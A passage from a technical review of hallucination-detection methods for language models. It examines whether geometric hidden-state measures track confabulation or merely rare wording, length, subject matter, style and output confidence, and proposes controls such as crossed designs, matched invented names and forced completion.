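A model's familiarity with a whole kind of text can also change that text's local dimension. *Less is More* (2025) further trained RoBERTa, an older language model, on 10,000 examples of conversations about services such as hotels and restaurants. The average local dimension of other conversations from the same dataset fell by 1.19 standard deviations, while that of Reddit comments and Wikipedia articles changed by only about 0.1. The measured text was the same before and after the extra training, so the drop came entirely from the change in the model. If rare names behave like unfamiliar text, they should have a higher local dimension than famous ones.

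Pedashenko and colleagues cite *Less is More* for the stronger claim that common tokens have simple neighbourhoods and rare or specialised terms need more dimensions. But the main experiments in that paper compare datasets and stages of training, not common and rare tokens.

Their own results complicate the claim, because medical papers are full of rare terms but had the lowest dimension of all the texts they measured. The dimension of the tokens within each text averaged 7.5 to 8 for scientific and technical writing, 8 to 9 for news and encyclopedias, and 9 to 10.5 for essays, opinions and fiction. It rose with the variety of words in a text and fell when words recurred from one sentence to the next. Medical papers repeat their technical terms, and this repetition seems to matter more than how rare the terms are elsewhere.

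Pedashenko and colleagues measured the dimension of 189 texts, each written at elementary, intermediate and advanced reading levels. The average was 9.5 for the elementary versions and 12.5 for the advanced ones, although the subject of each text stayed the same. The advanced versions presumably contain rarer words, but they also differ in sentence structure and variety of vocabulary, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rarity.

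Studies disagree about the dimension of incoherent text. Pedashenko and colleagues found extremely high dimensions for disconnected text from weak language models, whereas Lee and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues found low ones for shuffled text. The most likely explanation is that they measured different sets of points. Pedashenko and colleagues measured all the tokens within one text, and disconnected text keeps introducing new words. The other two groups compared the last tokens of thousands of texts, and a model may process scrambled texts similarly if it can't extract meaning from them.

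### Which way rarity should push each measure

Rare wording should usually raise linear measures such as effective rank, because it tends to be more varied and may weaken a direction that all the tokens share. Whether it raises or lowers the other measures depends on the model or on the kind of rarity.

| Measure | Rarity should raise it if | Rarity should lower it if |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, matrix entropy, participation ratio, stable rank, D-Score | the wording is more varied, or a shared outlier entry shrinks | rare tokens have short vectors that add little to the spectrum |
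| Log-determinant | rare tokens have longer vectors, or point in more distinct directions | rare tokens have shorter vectors |
| Local intrinsic dimension | the text is unfamiliar but coherent | the text is scrambled, or repeats a few rare terms |
| Inverse participation ratio | a few strongly active neurons stand out from weak activity elsewhere | more neurons become about as active as the strongest ones |

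If a researcher reports the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, as Brzezinka does, rare wording can produce a good detection result whether it raises or lowers the geometric measure. Choosing the best layer makes such a result more likely, because rarity may raise the measure in some layers and lower it in others.

### How high an AUROC rarity alone can produce

Suppose a score responds to rarity and to nothing else. Within the factual items and within the fabricated ones, it follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the fabricated items are rarer and their average is higher by $\delta$. The difference between a random fabricated item's score and a random factual item's score has an average of $\delta$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive, so

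$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below $x$. If rarity shifts the score by 1.5 standard deviations, the AUROC is $\Phi(1.06)$, or about 0.86. A shift of 0.5 gives 0.64, a shift of 1 gives 0.76, and a shift of 2 gives 0.92.

Even a modest response to frequency can produce a shift of 1.5 standard deviations. Suppose the score rises by half a standard deviation whenever a name becomes ten times rarer. If the famous names in a study occur a thousand times as often as the other names, the two groups will differ by 1.5 standard deviations. The score would still contain no information about truth, so among equally rare names it would separate true statements from false ones no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5.

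An even smaller shift could produce many published results. The D-Score's AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.67 on FAVA correspond to shifts of about 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations, and the Hidden Score's 0.81 on invented statements corresponds to about 1.2. A moderate effect of rarity would be enough to explain either result, though it may not have caused it. Separating the effect of rarity from that of falsehood requires experiments that hold rarity constant.

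### A signal that grows with the level of fabrication

In an informal study reported in the blog post *Confident confabulation is a variance signal, not a direction*, Hendricks (2026) gave one model about 124 prompts at five levels of fabrication, from ordinary factual questions at the lowest level to prompts built on largely or wholly invented premises at the highest levels. Hendricks sorted the responses into correct answers, confident confabulations, and replies that recognised the premise as false.

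The main metric, Δcosine, measures how much the model's internal representation moves from one step to the next. Its average did not differ significantly between correct answers and confabulations, but its variance was about seven times as high for confabulations. Its standard deviation also rose steadily with the level of fabrication, from about 0.009 at the lowest level to 0.024 at the second highest. Hendricks considers this trend the strongest evidence that the signal is a property of confabulation rather than noise.

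A steady trend makes chance a less likely explanation, but increasingly rare wording would be expected to produce the same trend. As a premise becomes more fabricated, the prompt and the answer are likely to contain more invented names and unusual combinations of words. Prompts that contradict known facts had the largest movements, about 3.3 times the overall average. Such a prompt can consist of very common words, as in "What did Napoleon do after winning at Waterloo?", so token frequency might not explain its effect. The frequency of word combinations still could, because "Napoleon" and "winning at Waterloo" rarely occur together. The post doesn't describe a control for either kind of frequency.

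The effect is also small enough that rare wording could explain it. The absolute value of Δcosine differed by 0.58 standard deviations between correct answers and confabulations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.66, and the best combination of features reached 0.72. Hendricks notes that outliers drive the difference in variance, so a few prompts with very unusual wording could account for much of that difference.

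If rare wording always pushed Δcosine in the same direction, the average should have changed along with the spread, but Hendricks found no trend in the average. For rarity to explain the results, it would have to make the movements larger in both directions, or raise Δcosine for some prompts and lower it for others. This is possible, since an invented name and an odd combination of familiar words could affect a model differently, but Hendricks did not test it.

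Hendricks also found no significant difference between the groups in the model's state before it began to answer. This doesn't rule out an effect of the prompt's wording, because a sample of about 124 prompts could easily miss a modest difference. Rare wording could also affect the state later, when the model writes rare names in its answer.

Rarity is least likely to confound the comparison between confabulations and replies that recognised a false premise, because both usually follow fabricated prompts. Δcosine separated these with an AUROC of 0.68. But replies that reject a premise are worded very differently from replies that accept it, so the kind of answer becomes a confound in place of rarity.

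## Length, subject matter, style and output confidence as rival explanations

Like rare wording, an answer's length, subject or writing style can change a geometric measure even when nothing in the answer is false. A measure may also track only how confident the model is about its next token, which can be calculated from the output probabilities without using hidden states.

### Adding one fault at a time

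To find out what the measures respond to, Yeats and colleagues took correct answers and added one fault at a time. They began with 550 questions with numerical answers: 400 multiplications of two numbers between 40 and 59, 70 questions about the year of a historical event, and 80 questions about how often a word appears in a list. Every response follows the same template, as in "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438."

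The researchers ran each question and response through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and computed the Hidden Score, matrix entropy and Attention Score. The model did not write any of the responses, so the experiment shows how it processes faulty text, not what happens inside it when it confabulates. Each fault had three levels of severity. The table gives AUROCs for the most severe level, with all three subjects pooled and each figure taken from the best layer.

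| Fault | Hidden Score | Matrix entropy | Attention Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| "Not" before the right number | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Response to a question on another subject | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Four repetitions with conflicting numbers | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Response cut off after 70% | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

Of these faults, wrong numbers are the most similar to confabulation. All three measures separated them least well, even though the numbers were off by large amounts: 100 to 999 in maths, 21 to 50 years in history and 3 in counting.

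The high AUROCs for irrelevant responses may reflect only repeated text. A correct response quotes the question from the prompt word for word, so many of its tokens have near-duplicates, which keep the volume small. An irrelevant response quotes a different question, so it lacks these duplicates. The Hidden Score separated these responses best at the first layer, where the model has done little processing of the text's meaning.

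### Length

The Hidden Score and matrix entropy gave nearly opposite results on repeated and cut-off responses. In maths, the Hidden Score had an AUROC of 0.00 for repetition and 0.99 for cut-off responses, while matrix entropy had 0.99 and 0.00. Length alone would produce this pattern, although Yeats and colleagues conclude that different measures detect different types of hallucination. The Hidden Score is an average per token and tends to fall as a text gets longer, especially if the text repeats itself. Matrix entropy is not averaged per token, and it can rise with length because the hidden states of a longer text have more directions over which to spread. The experiment does not include a version that repeats the correct answer four times, which would show whether the conflicting numbers matter.

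Length also varies a lot in answers that models write themselves. *The Illusion of Progress* found that wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, and compared several detectors with length on three question sets. For the AUROCs in the table, a language model judged whether answers were correct, and the prompts included five example answers.

| Score | Correlation with length, Llama-3.1-8B | Correlation with length, Mistral-7B | AUROC, Llama-3.1-8B | AUROC, Mistral-7B |
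|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Effective rank | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Length of one answer | | | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Average length of the sampled answers | | | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Effective rank does about as well as the length of a single answer, and EigenScore about as well as the average length. The Hidden Score correlates more weakly with length, and the sign of the correlation depends on the model (−0.19 for Llama and 0.31 for Mistral).

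Any good detector should correlate slightly with length, because longer answers are more often wrong. If scores follow a normal curve and half the answers are wrong, an AUROC of 0.67 for length corresponds to a correlation of 0.30 with being wrong, and EigenScore's 0.75 corresponds to 0.43. If being wrong were the only link between EigenScore and length, their correlation would be about 0.30 × 0.43, or 0.13, but the measured correlation for Llama was 0.83.

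The effective rank of a matrix of token states is partly tied to length, because it cannot exceed the number of tokens. EigenScore uses one vector per answer, so answer length does not change its maximum. Its high correlation with length more likely arises because longer answers give a model more ways to vary its phrasing, and so more ways for the final tokens to differ.

Length could still be a real symptom of confabulation. *The Illusion of Progress* suggests that models elaborate to keep a wrong answer coherent, and that one error leads to others. If so, a hidden-state detector that tracks length would be picking up real evidence of confabulation, but counting words would work just as well.

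Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, show how to check for this confound. Their score uses only the model's output probabilities, measuring how concentrated the probability is among the 100 most likely candidates for the first meaningful token of an answer. Its correlation with answer length was between −0.11 and −0.25 across three models and two question sets. They then removed the part of each variable that correctness could predict. The remaining correlation was at most 0.04 in size on PopQA, but still about −0.18 for two of the models on TriviaQA. By the rough calculation above, the same adjustment would barely change EigenScore's correlation with length, leaving it at about 0.8 for Llama and 0.9 for Mistral.

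Length can predict hallucinations better when it varies more between responses. *HalluCXR* (2026) tested models that interpret chest X-rays and found that a classifier using only response length predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the model's confidence, the type of question and the category of case raised this only to 0.858. But for targeted questions with uniformly short answers, length had an AUROC of 0.449, slightly worse than guessing.

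Another check is to compare only answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divided answers into four equal groups by length, and its detector, the Latent Critic, had AUROCs between 0.955 and 0.980 in all four. Length differences between the groups cannot explain those results. But answers in the longest group ranged from 174 to 854 characters, so length could still have had some influence within it. The AUROC for the longest tenth was 0.865, with wide uncertainty because it contained only 31 answers.

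### Subject matter

The Hidden Score detected large errors well in maths (AUROC 0.92), moderately in history (0.69) and hardly at all in counting (0.53). With the three subjects pooled, its AUROC was 0.57. Yeats and colleagues explain that scores differ more between subjects than between right and wrong answers, so no single threshold works for all three.

A short calculation shows how this lowers the pooled AUROC. Suppose the subjects' scores do not overlap at all. A random wrong answer and a random right answer come from the same subject about a third of the time, and their scores are then in the expected order in 71% of cases, the average of the three AUROCs. In the other two thirds of cases, the subjects alone determine the order, which is as expected half the time. The pooled AUROC should therefore be

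$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.71 + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.5 = 0.57$$

This equals the measured value, and the same calculation for matrix entropy gives 0.56, which also matches. The agreement is partly luck, because the best layer differed between subjects, but it suggests that differences between subjects hid nearly all of the signal in mixed data.

Subject matter can also make a detector look better than it is. In this experiment, right and wrong answers covered the three subjects equally. Suppose instead that 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right answers are about history, and that history answers always score higher than the rest. In 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs of one wrong and one right answer, only the wrong answer is about history, so it scores higher. In another 32%, both answers are about history or neither is, and the wrong answer scores higher half the time. The AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80,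 even though the score depends only on whether the answer is about history.

### Comparing an answer with altered copies of itself

Yeats and colleagues remove the effect of subject matter by comparing each response with copies of itself that contain a different answer. They add −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number, run the model on all six copies, and compute

$$f^* = \frac{f - \mu}{s}$$

where $f$ is the original response's score on some measure, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the copies' scores. They call this perturbation normalisation. Suppose a correct maths response scores 5.0 and its copies average 5.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, while a correct history response scores 8.0 and its copies average 8.3 with the same standard deviation. Both have a normalised score of −3, although the original scores were far apart. A correct response should score lower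 than its copies, all of which are wrong. A wrong response should look much like its copies, so its normalised score should be close to zero.

The method worked very well on the smallest errors (up to 9 in maths, up to 5 years in history and 1 in counting). With the subjects pooled, the Hidden Score's AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.96. Matrix entropy also reached 0.96, and the Attention Score rose from 0.55 to 0.89.

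Applying this to ordinary text would be harder. Each response needs seven forward passes instead of one, and the answer must first be located within the response, which the researchers suggest doing with another language model. The method also needs a set of plausible alternative answers. Small changes are an obvious choice for a number, but there is no equally natural set for a person's name or an explanation of how a drug works.

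The choice of alternatives may also have made these errors easier to detect. The six alternatives always include the true answer when a counting answer is wrong by 1, and they include it for about 60% of the small errors in history and a third of those in maths. They would rarely include the true date for a made-up birthday. However, normalisation also separated larger errors well in the later layers, so the method does not depend entirely on including the true answer.

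A more serious concern is that the normalised score may only show which number the model assigns the highest probability. The copies are identical up to the answer, and a token's hidden state cannot depend on later tokens, so any difference between their scores must come from the answer and what follows it. The score does not measure exactly the same thing as the answer's probability, which the model begins to compute just before it processes the answer, but an unexpected number may well change the hidden states that follow. The method also worked best at the last two of the 32 layers, where hidden states are closest to the output. Normalising the answer's log-probability in the same way would test this concern directly, but Yeats and colleagues do not report such a test.

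If the score reflects likelihood, it may not work on the model's own answers. The researchers supplied the wrong numbers in this experiment, and the model may have assigned many of them a low probability. A model that makes up a number usually writes one it assigns a high probability, so the altered copies could score worse than the original even when the original is false.

### Writing style

In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) studied style using text embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes from finished text. They show how much a detector can learn from the words alone, without the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer.

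One test used TruthfulQA, which pairs each of 817 questions with a truthful answer and a false one based on a common misconception. Marín trained a classifier on the embeddings, and it reached an AUROC of 0.731. Marín attributes this to style, since the truthful answers are longer and more hedged while the false ones are short and direct. This is plausible, but Marín did not test it separately, for example by rewriting all the answers in one style.

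A probe trained on hidden states could use the same cues, because hidden states also carry information about wording. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested three kinds of probe on TruthfulQA, using hidden states from twelve models. The average AUROCs were 0.67, 0.71 and 0.72, slightly below that of Marín's classifier, although the best single result, with Qwen2.5-72B, was 0.87. The two studies used different models and divided the data differently, so the comparison is rough. True answers are longer in TruthfulQA, whereas *The Illusion of Progress* found that wrong answers are longer when models write freely. A detector that relied on length would therefore need opposite rules for the two kinds of data.

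Text alone is even more informative in HaluEval, a dataset in which ChatGPT wrote the false answers. Marín separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.941 just by measuring how similar each answer's embedding was to the question's. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained a probe on changes between hidden states in the upper layers and got an AUROC of 0.96 using the answers supplied with HaluEval. When the model generated its own answers, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.62. The texts and the errors both changed, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of style precisely.

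Marín also built a set of 212 questions for which a non-expert wrote false answers from memory. The true and false answers to each question differed in length by no more than 20%. The true answer was more similar to the question than the false one in 88% to 97% of HaluEval pairs, depending on the embedding model, but in only 69% to 78% of the new pairs.

An instruction to fabricate cannot by itself explain why HaluEval is so easy. Marín argues that text written under such an instruction contains traces of it, but when Marín had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write false answers to the same 212 questions this way, the rate was still only 73% to 76%. HaluEval's true and false answers are also much less similar to each other than those in the new set, which suggests larger differences in wording or form.

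### Output confidence

Unlike length or style, low output confidence is a sign of missing knowledge, because a model that lacks a fact should be less confident in its next token. A geometric measure that tracked only confidence could still detect confabulations, but it would add no information beyond the output probabilities. Hidden-state measures should therefore be judged by how much they improve a good detector based on the output.

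A weak baseline exaggerates the advantage of hidden states over output confidence. On HaluBench, a set of questions and answers from several fields, Hussain and Kantarcioglu got an AUROC of 0.91 from probes on hidden states and 0.56 from the average log-probability of an answer's tokens. But a classifier that also used the minimum, variance and trend of the log-probabilities reached 0.76, which closed more than half of the gap.

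A simple measure of the output can do well. Gabriel and Wang's first-token score averaged an AUROC of 0.820, against 0.793 for agreement in meaning between an answer and ten further samples. The two scores had an average correlation of 0.67, and combining them raised the AUROC by only about 0.02 over the first-token score alone.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a much stronger baseline from the prompt, the full response, the answer, the answer's length and format, output probabilities, and agreement between samples. They measured its AUROC before and after adding the score from a hidden-state probe.

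The open-ended task tests for something close to confabulation. A model reads a description of a cyberattack technique or software weakness and has to give its catalogue identifier. The response counts as an error if it contains an identifier that does not exist. The second task consists of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity.

| Task and model | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
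|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Identifiers, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

Hidden states performed far better on their own in the identifier task, but they added much less to the baseline. A better way of reading Qwen's hidden states raised their AUROC to 0.978, yet adding them to the baseline still improved it by only 0.004. The baseline also depended heavily on the identifiers themselves. For Qwen, a classifier that saw only the identifier strings reached 0.983. The same identifier could appear in both training and test data, so the classifier may have learned which particular strings were fake. The result does not show how well either kind of detector would handle unseen identifiers.

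The absolute gains also make the two tasks look more different than they are. One minus the AUROC is the share of pairs that a detector puts in the wrong order. For Llama, adding hidden states cut this share from 2.9% to 2.5% on identifiers and from 23.1% to 19.3% on multiple choice, relative reductions of 14% and 17%. The reductions for Qwen were 14% and 16%. Hidden states therefore helped modestly, and by a similar relative amount, in all four cases. The strong baseline on identifiers left little room for a larger absolute gain.

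*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) measured how much a trained probe's score overlaps with output confidence. The target was the model's loss on each token, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the actual next token. In GPT-2, the probe's score had a rank correlation of 0.514 with the loss. Controlling for the probability of the model's top choice and the length of the hidden-state vector reduced the correlation to 0.289. Also controlling for how evenly the model spread its probability over all tokens reduced it to 0.211. Across 14 models, the first two controls removed an average of 60% of the correlation (range 44% to 76%).

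Untrained measures lost their signal after the controls. At layer 11 of GPT-2, the trained probe still had a correlation of 0.282, but activation entropy, which like Brzezinka's measure describes the spread within one vector, had a correlation of −0.11, and vector length had one of −0.002. A low-confidence token may therefore produce a more spread-out vector without the spread adding any further information about the error.

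The probe's direction also helps explain why measures of effective dimensionality might miss such a signal. It was almost perpendicular to the direction along which GPT-2's hidden states vary most, and the ten directions of greatest variation together accounted for only 3.7% of it. Stable rank and the participation ratio depend mainly on the directions of greatest variation, so a change along the probe's direction would hardly affect them.

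Carmichael's results concern next-token prediction, and a model can predict the next token correctly even when the claim it belongs to is false. On TruthfulQA questions that three larger models answered falsely but confidently, probes trained in the same way had AUROCs of 0.50, 0.57 and 0.56. Some information about surprising tokens remains after controlling for confidence, but it was of little use for detecting fluent falsehoods.

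## Controls that separate wording from confabulation

Fabricated and factual items usually differ in several ways, including the rarity of their wording, their length and how much information the model has about the subject. A control removes one of these differences to test whether the signal remains. The other differences are still there, so a detector that passes one control may fail another.

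### Invented names with matched frequencies

A researcher can build invented names from tokens that are as common as those in the famous names. This takes care because token length and capitalisation also vary with frequency. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varies token frequency to see how it affects the circuits that researchers find inside models. It divides the vocabulary into five main frequency bands, using token counts from The Pile, the text on which the Pythia models trained. It uses only lowercase tokens and gives every band the same distribution of lengths.

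Swapping parts is easier with names. "Lionel Messi" and "Robert Lewandowski" become "Lionel Lewandowski" and "Robert Messi". If every first name and surname appears once in each group, the real and swapped groups contain the same tokens. If a measure still separates the groups, the difference cannot come from single-token frequency or the variety of the parts.

The score could still reflect combination frequency. Suppose a first name and a surname are one token each, and each makes up one in a million tokens of a trillion-token training text. If they occurred independently, they would appear side by side about once. A celebrity's name made of two equally common tokens might appear 100,000 times. If the score rose by half a standard deviation for every factor of ten, as in the earlier example, this difference alone would produce an AUROC of 0.96.

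Swapped names are also not entirely unknown to the model, since "Robert Messi" may activate some of what it has learned about Lionel Messi.

Matching combination frequency requires names that are common but do not identify anyone in particular. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built SyntHal, a set of 3,000 questions about made-up subjects. One question asks for the father of "Emily Brown", and another for the profession of "Busu Bobaka". "Emily Brown" must be a far more common combination, but the model has no particular person to recall in either case. If the hidden states for names like "Emily Brown" differed from those for equally common celebrity names, combination frequency could not be the reason. But a name that many people share might activate several weak associations at once, which could also affect the spread of the hidden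 states.

Invented names also need checking, because some are real. Lu and colleagues searched Wikipedia and Wikidata for the subjects of their 3,000 prompts and found exact or close matches for only five prompts, all about superheroes with names such as "Captain Lake". They acknowledge that the scarcity of matches makes it likely that the model lacks the answers but does not prove that the names never occur in its training text.

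Approximate matching is useful if the researcher reports what remains unmatched. Brzezinka gives the invented names roughly the same length as the famous ones and reports the remaining mismatch as a lexical baseline for each field. A geometric measure has to clearly outperform such a baseline before it counts as evidence about the model's knowledge.

### Obscure but real names

Brzezinka used the names of obscure real people to rule out artificial-looking strings as the main source of the signal, but this control does not separate combination frequency from familiarity. Choosing obscure people with very common names would reduce the frequency difference, although the model might then confuse them with others of the same name.

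### Crossing rare wording with false content

The usual comparison sets true statements in common wording against false statements in rare wording. A crossed design adds the two missing combinations.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent wording | Tokyo is the capital of Japan. | Madrid is the capital of Japan. |
| Rare wording | Funafuti is the capital of Tuvalu. | Ngerulmud is the capital of Tuvalu. |

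A full set would also include "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and "Ngerulmud is the capital of Palau", so every city and country appears equally often in true and false statements. The possible explanations then predict different patterns of spread.

| What raises the spread | Frequent, true | Frequent, false | Rare, true | Rare, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False content | low | high | low | high |
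| Rare wording | low | low | high | high |
| An unfamiliar entity | low | low | high | high |
| False content and rare wording | low | medium | medium | high |

All four rows predict the same result for the usual comparison between the "frequent, true" and "rare, false" cells. If false content adds $a$ to the score and rare wording adds $b$, that comparison measures only $a + b$. With all four cells, the effect of false content can be estimated separately:

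$$a = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\text{frequent, false} - \text{frequent, true}) + (\text{rare, false} - \text{rare, true})\big]$$

Suppose the average scores, from left to right in the table, are 10, 11, 14 and 15. The usual comparison gives a difference of 5 points, which a researcher might attribute entirely to confabulation. The crossed design shows that false content accounts for 1 point and rare wording for 4.

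The design cannot separate rare wording from an unfamiliar entity, because those two rows of the table are identical. It also doesn't control for how often words occur together, which differs between true and false statements. For example, "Tokyo" and "Japan" occur together much more often than "Madrid" and "Japan". In common misconceptions the false combination is the more frequent one, but a model that repeats a misconception is recalling it rather than confabulating.

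The "frequent, false" cell is difficult to fill with real confabulations. "Madrid is the capital of Japan" contradicts what a model has learned instead of filling a gap in it. The made-up tax rule in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* is a better example. The paper describes a pattern called register preservation, in which people who don't know an answer change the facts but keep the vocabulary of the field. The true and false answers then use much the same words, and according to the paper, their text embeddings should lie close together. If a measure still separated such answers, rare vocabulary would be an unlikely explanation. However, people wrote these answers, and a language model may process its own inventions differently.

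### Scrambled text and lists of names

Shuffling the words of a text preserves its length and token frequencies but destroys its claims. If a hidden-state measure differs just as much between fabricated and factual texts after shuffling, it is responding to something other than the claims. If the difference disappears, token frequency alone cannot have caused it, because the frequencies have not changed.

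A difference that disappears after shuffling is only weak evidence that the measure responds to falsehood. Shuffling splits up names like "Robert Lewandowski", so the famous names become rare combinations too. Lee and colleagues found that shuffling raises linear dimension and collapses nonlinear dimension, and changes that large could hide a small difference between two kinds of text.

A better version of this control keeps each name whole and removes the claim around it, for example by presenting the names as a list. Famous and invented names still differ in how often their parts appear together, so any difference between the two lists must come from wording or familiarity. A difference that appeared only in sentences would count against a pure wording explanation. Familiarity could still explain it, because a question about a famous footballer prompts the model to retrieve facts that a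 list might not.

### Scores computed on input embeddings

Input embeddings carry no information about context, so the AUROC of a measure computed on them shows how well word choice alone separates the two groups. If the AUROC is 0.5 at the input and much higher in later layers, single-token frequency is less likely to explain the separation, although later layers can still amplify a difference that the measure misses at the input. The control does not test the effects of familiarity or the frequency of token combinations, which affect only later layers.

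A useful test must apply the measure to the tokens that differ between prompts, such as those of the names or answers. Many detectors use only the last token of the prompt, which is often the same colon or question mark across prompts. All prompts then have the same vector at the input, so the AUROC there is 0.5 however different the names are.

Korun (2026), in *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, found a clear difference in the input embeddings of GPT-2. The experiment used 15 prompts of each of three kinds:

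- openings with almost no content, such as "It is"
- ambiguous openings, such as "She picked up the bat and"
- technical combinations that GPT-2 had almost certainly never encountered, such as "The xenoplasmic refractometry of late-Holocene"

Korun calls the failures expected after the technical prompts "coverage gaps". GPT-2 continued each prompt for 60 tokens, and Korun repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds.

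The embeddings of the generated tokens had an average length of 3.22 after technical prompts and 3.11 after each of the other kinds. The technical prompts had the highest average in all 20 runs. The difference between technical and ambiguous prompts was statistically significant in 18 runs, and in 14 after correction for multiple comparisons. The median effect size is equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.81. Korun attributes the difference to rarer vocabulary, which fits Quemy's finding that rarer tokens have longer embeddings in GPT-2.

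In the last layer, the order reversed. Hidden states had an average length of 237 for technical prompts, 246 for near-empty prompts and 244 for ambiguous ones. Technical prompts had the shortest hidden states in 19 of 20 runs, but the difference was significant in at most four. Korun interprets the reversal as lower internal confidence. It shows that the last layer does not simply carry forward the embedding lengths, but rare wording could still be the cause, because later layers also process rare words differently. Korun acknowledges this confound. Korun also labelled the prompts rather than the continuations, so the experiment does not establish that any particular continuation was a hallucination.

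### Forced completion

Another control keeps the question the same and changes only the answer. For *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) wrote 300 questions about financial compliance, medicine and transport, each with a right and a wrong answer. One question is whether a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, should use aspirin or acetaminophen for a headache. The model processes the question alone, then with the right answer attached, then with the wrong one. Marín calls this forced completion because the model does not choose the answer.

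At each layer, Marín measures how the answers move the hidden state away from its value for the question alone:

$$d^{+} = h^{+} - h^{q}, \qquad d^{-} = h^{-} - h^{q}$$

Here $h^{q}$ is the hidden state for the question, and $h^{+}$ and $h^{-}$ are the hidden states with the right and wrong answers. In six models, the movements from $h^{q}$ to $h^{+}$ and from $h^{q}$ to $h^{-}$ had nearly the same average length, with ratios within 5.5% of 1. The cosine similarity between their directions fell from 1.00 (identical) at the input to between 0.65 and 0.80 in the middle layers. The accuracy of probes that distinguished right from wrong answers rose from chance at the input to a peak of 0.74 to 0.85.

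Pairing removes any effect of rare wording in the question, so a measure that separates the paired answers cannot be responding to an unusual name in the prompt. Pairing also removes most differences in subject matter. The altered copies in Yeats and colleagues' perturbation normalisation have the same advantages.

Marín also states that the pairing removes the effect of token frequency, but this does not follow. The right and wrong answers are different words, and Marín's rules require only that each is a single token and makes sense in its field, not that the two are equally common. Many of the questions also contain a superficial cue that favours the wrong answer, so the wrong answers might tend to be more obvious and more common words.

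Using every answer equally often as the right one and the wrong one would solve this problem by giving the right and wrong answers identical token frequencies. For example, "drive" is right for a trip to a car wash 100 metres away, while "walk" is right for most other trips of that length. The right and wrong answers could still differ in how often each occurs with the words of its question.

The chance-level probe accuracy at the input may not rule out a token-frequency confound, because the cosine similarity of 1.00 there is suspicious. Different answer tokens have different embeddings, so the movements should already point in different directions at the input. We would expect 1.00 only if the recorded token was the same in both runs. Marín's method calls for single-token answers, but the sample answers in the paper are whole sentences that end in a full stop. If the experiment recorded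 the last token of such sentences, it compared one full stop with another. Later differences could then come from anything earlier in the two sentences, including their length and vocabulary.

Marín identifies one missing control, a third run with an unrelated token that is as common as the real answers. After a wrong answer, the later layers of the largest models favour that answer over the right one by about 11.5 to 1. This could mean that the model processes wrong answers distinctively, or just that the hidden state reflects whatever token the model has been given. If an unrelated token had the same effect, the second explanation would be more likely.

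The probes also transferred poorly between some subjects. At the final layer, probes trained on finance and tested on medicine, or the reverse, had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.96. When either the training or the test subject was transport, AUROCs were only 0.52 to 0.74. A general sign of falsehood should transfer better than this, so part of what the probes learned was probably specific to the questions.

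### Teaching a model arbitrary facts

An experimenter who teaches a model new facts knows which ones it has had the chance to learn. In *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026) created 1,600 identifiers, from E000000 to E001599, and gave each a random five-digit code. They taught the codes to Qwen2.5-3B by training a small set of added weights, then asked about identifiers the model had never seen, starting at E002000. The trained model confabulated, inventing codes for these identifiers.

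The taught and untaught identifiers look almost the same, so the design removes most of the wording difference between famous and invented names. The codes are random, so the model cannot work them out from a pattern. If a measure separated the two groups, the rarity of ordinary names and words could not explain it.

Liang and colleagues measure how far the hidden state for a question lies from the nearest "basin centre". Each centre $m_i$ is the average hidden state for one taught identifier across several phrasings of the question:

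$$\text{margin}(x) = \min_i \lVert h(x) - m_i \rVert$$

The average margin was 22 for taught identifiers and 133 for untaught ones, and the two groups did not overlap. Across 450 questions, which also included new phrasings and prompts that supplied a code, the margin predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.968 for the entropy of the model's digit predictions.

These results do not apply to effective dimensionality, because the margin measures distance to stored examples rather than spread. The study also tested hidden-state variance, which is closer to a measure of spread, and its correlation with correctness was only −0.16, compared with −0.94 for the margin.

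The identifiers are not perfectly matched either. Every taught identifier has 0 or 1 as its third digit, while the untaught ones begin at E002000, so their third digit is at least 2. Assigning identifiers to the two groups at random would remove this clue.

A more basic problem is that teaching a fact also makes its wording more common. Each taught identifier appeared about 100 times in the training data, and the model went through the data ten times. Untaught identifiers never appeared. The experiment therefore recreates the difference in combination frequency between famous and invented names, although on a smaller scale. A third group of identifiers would separate the two explanations:

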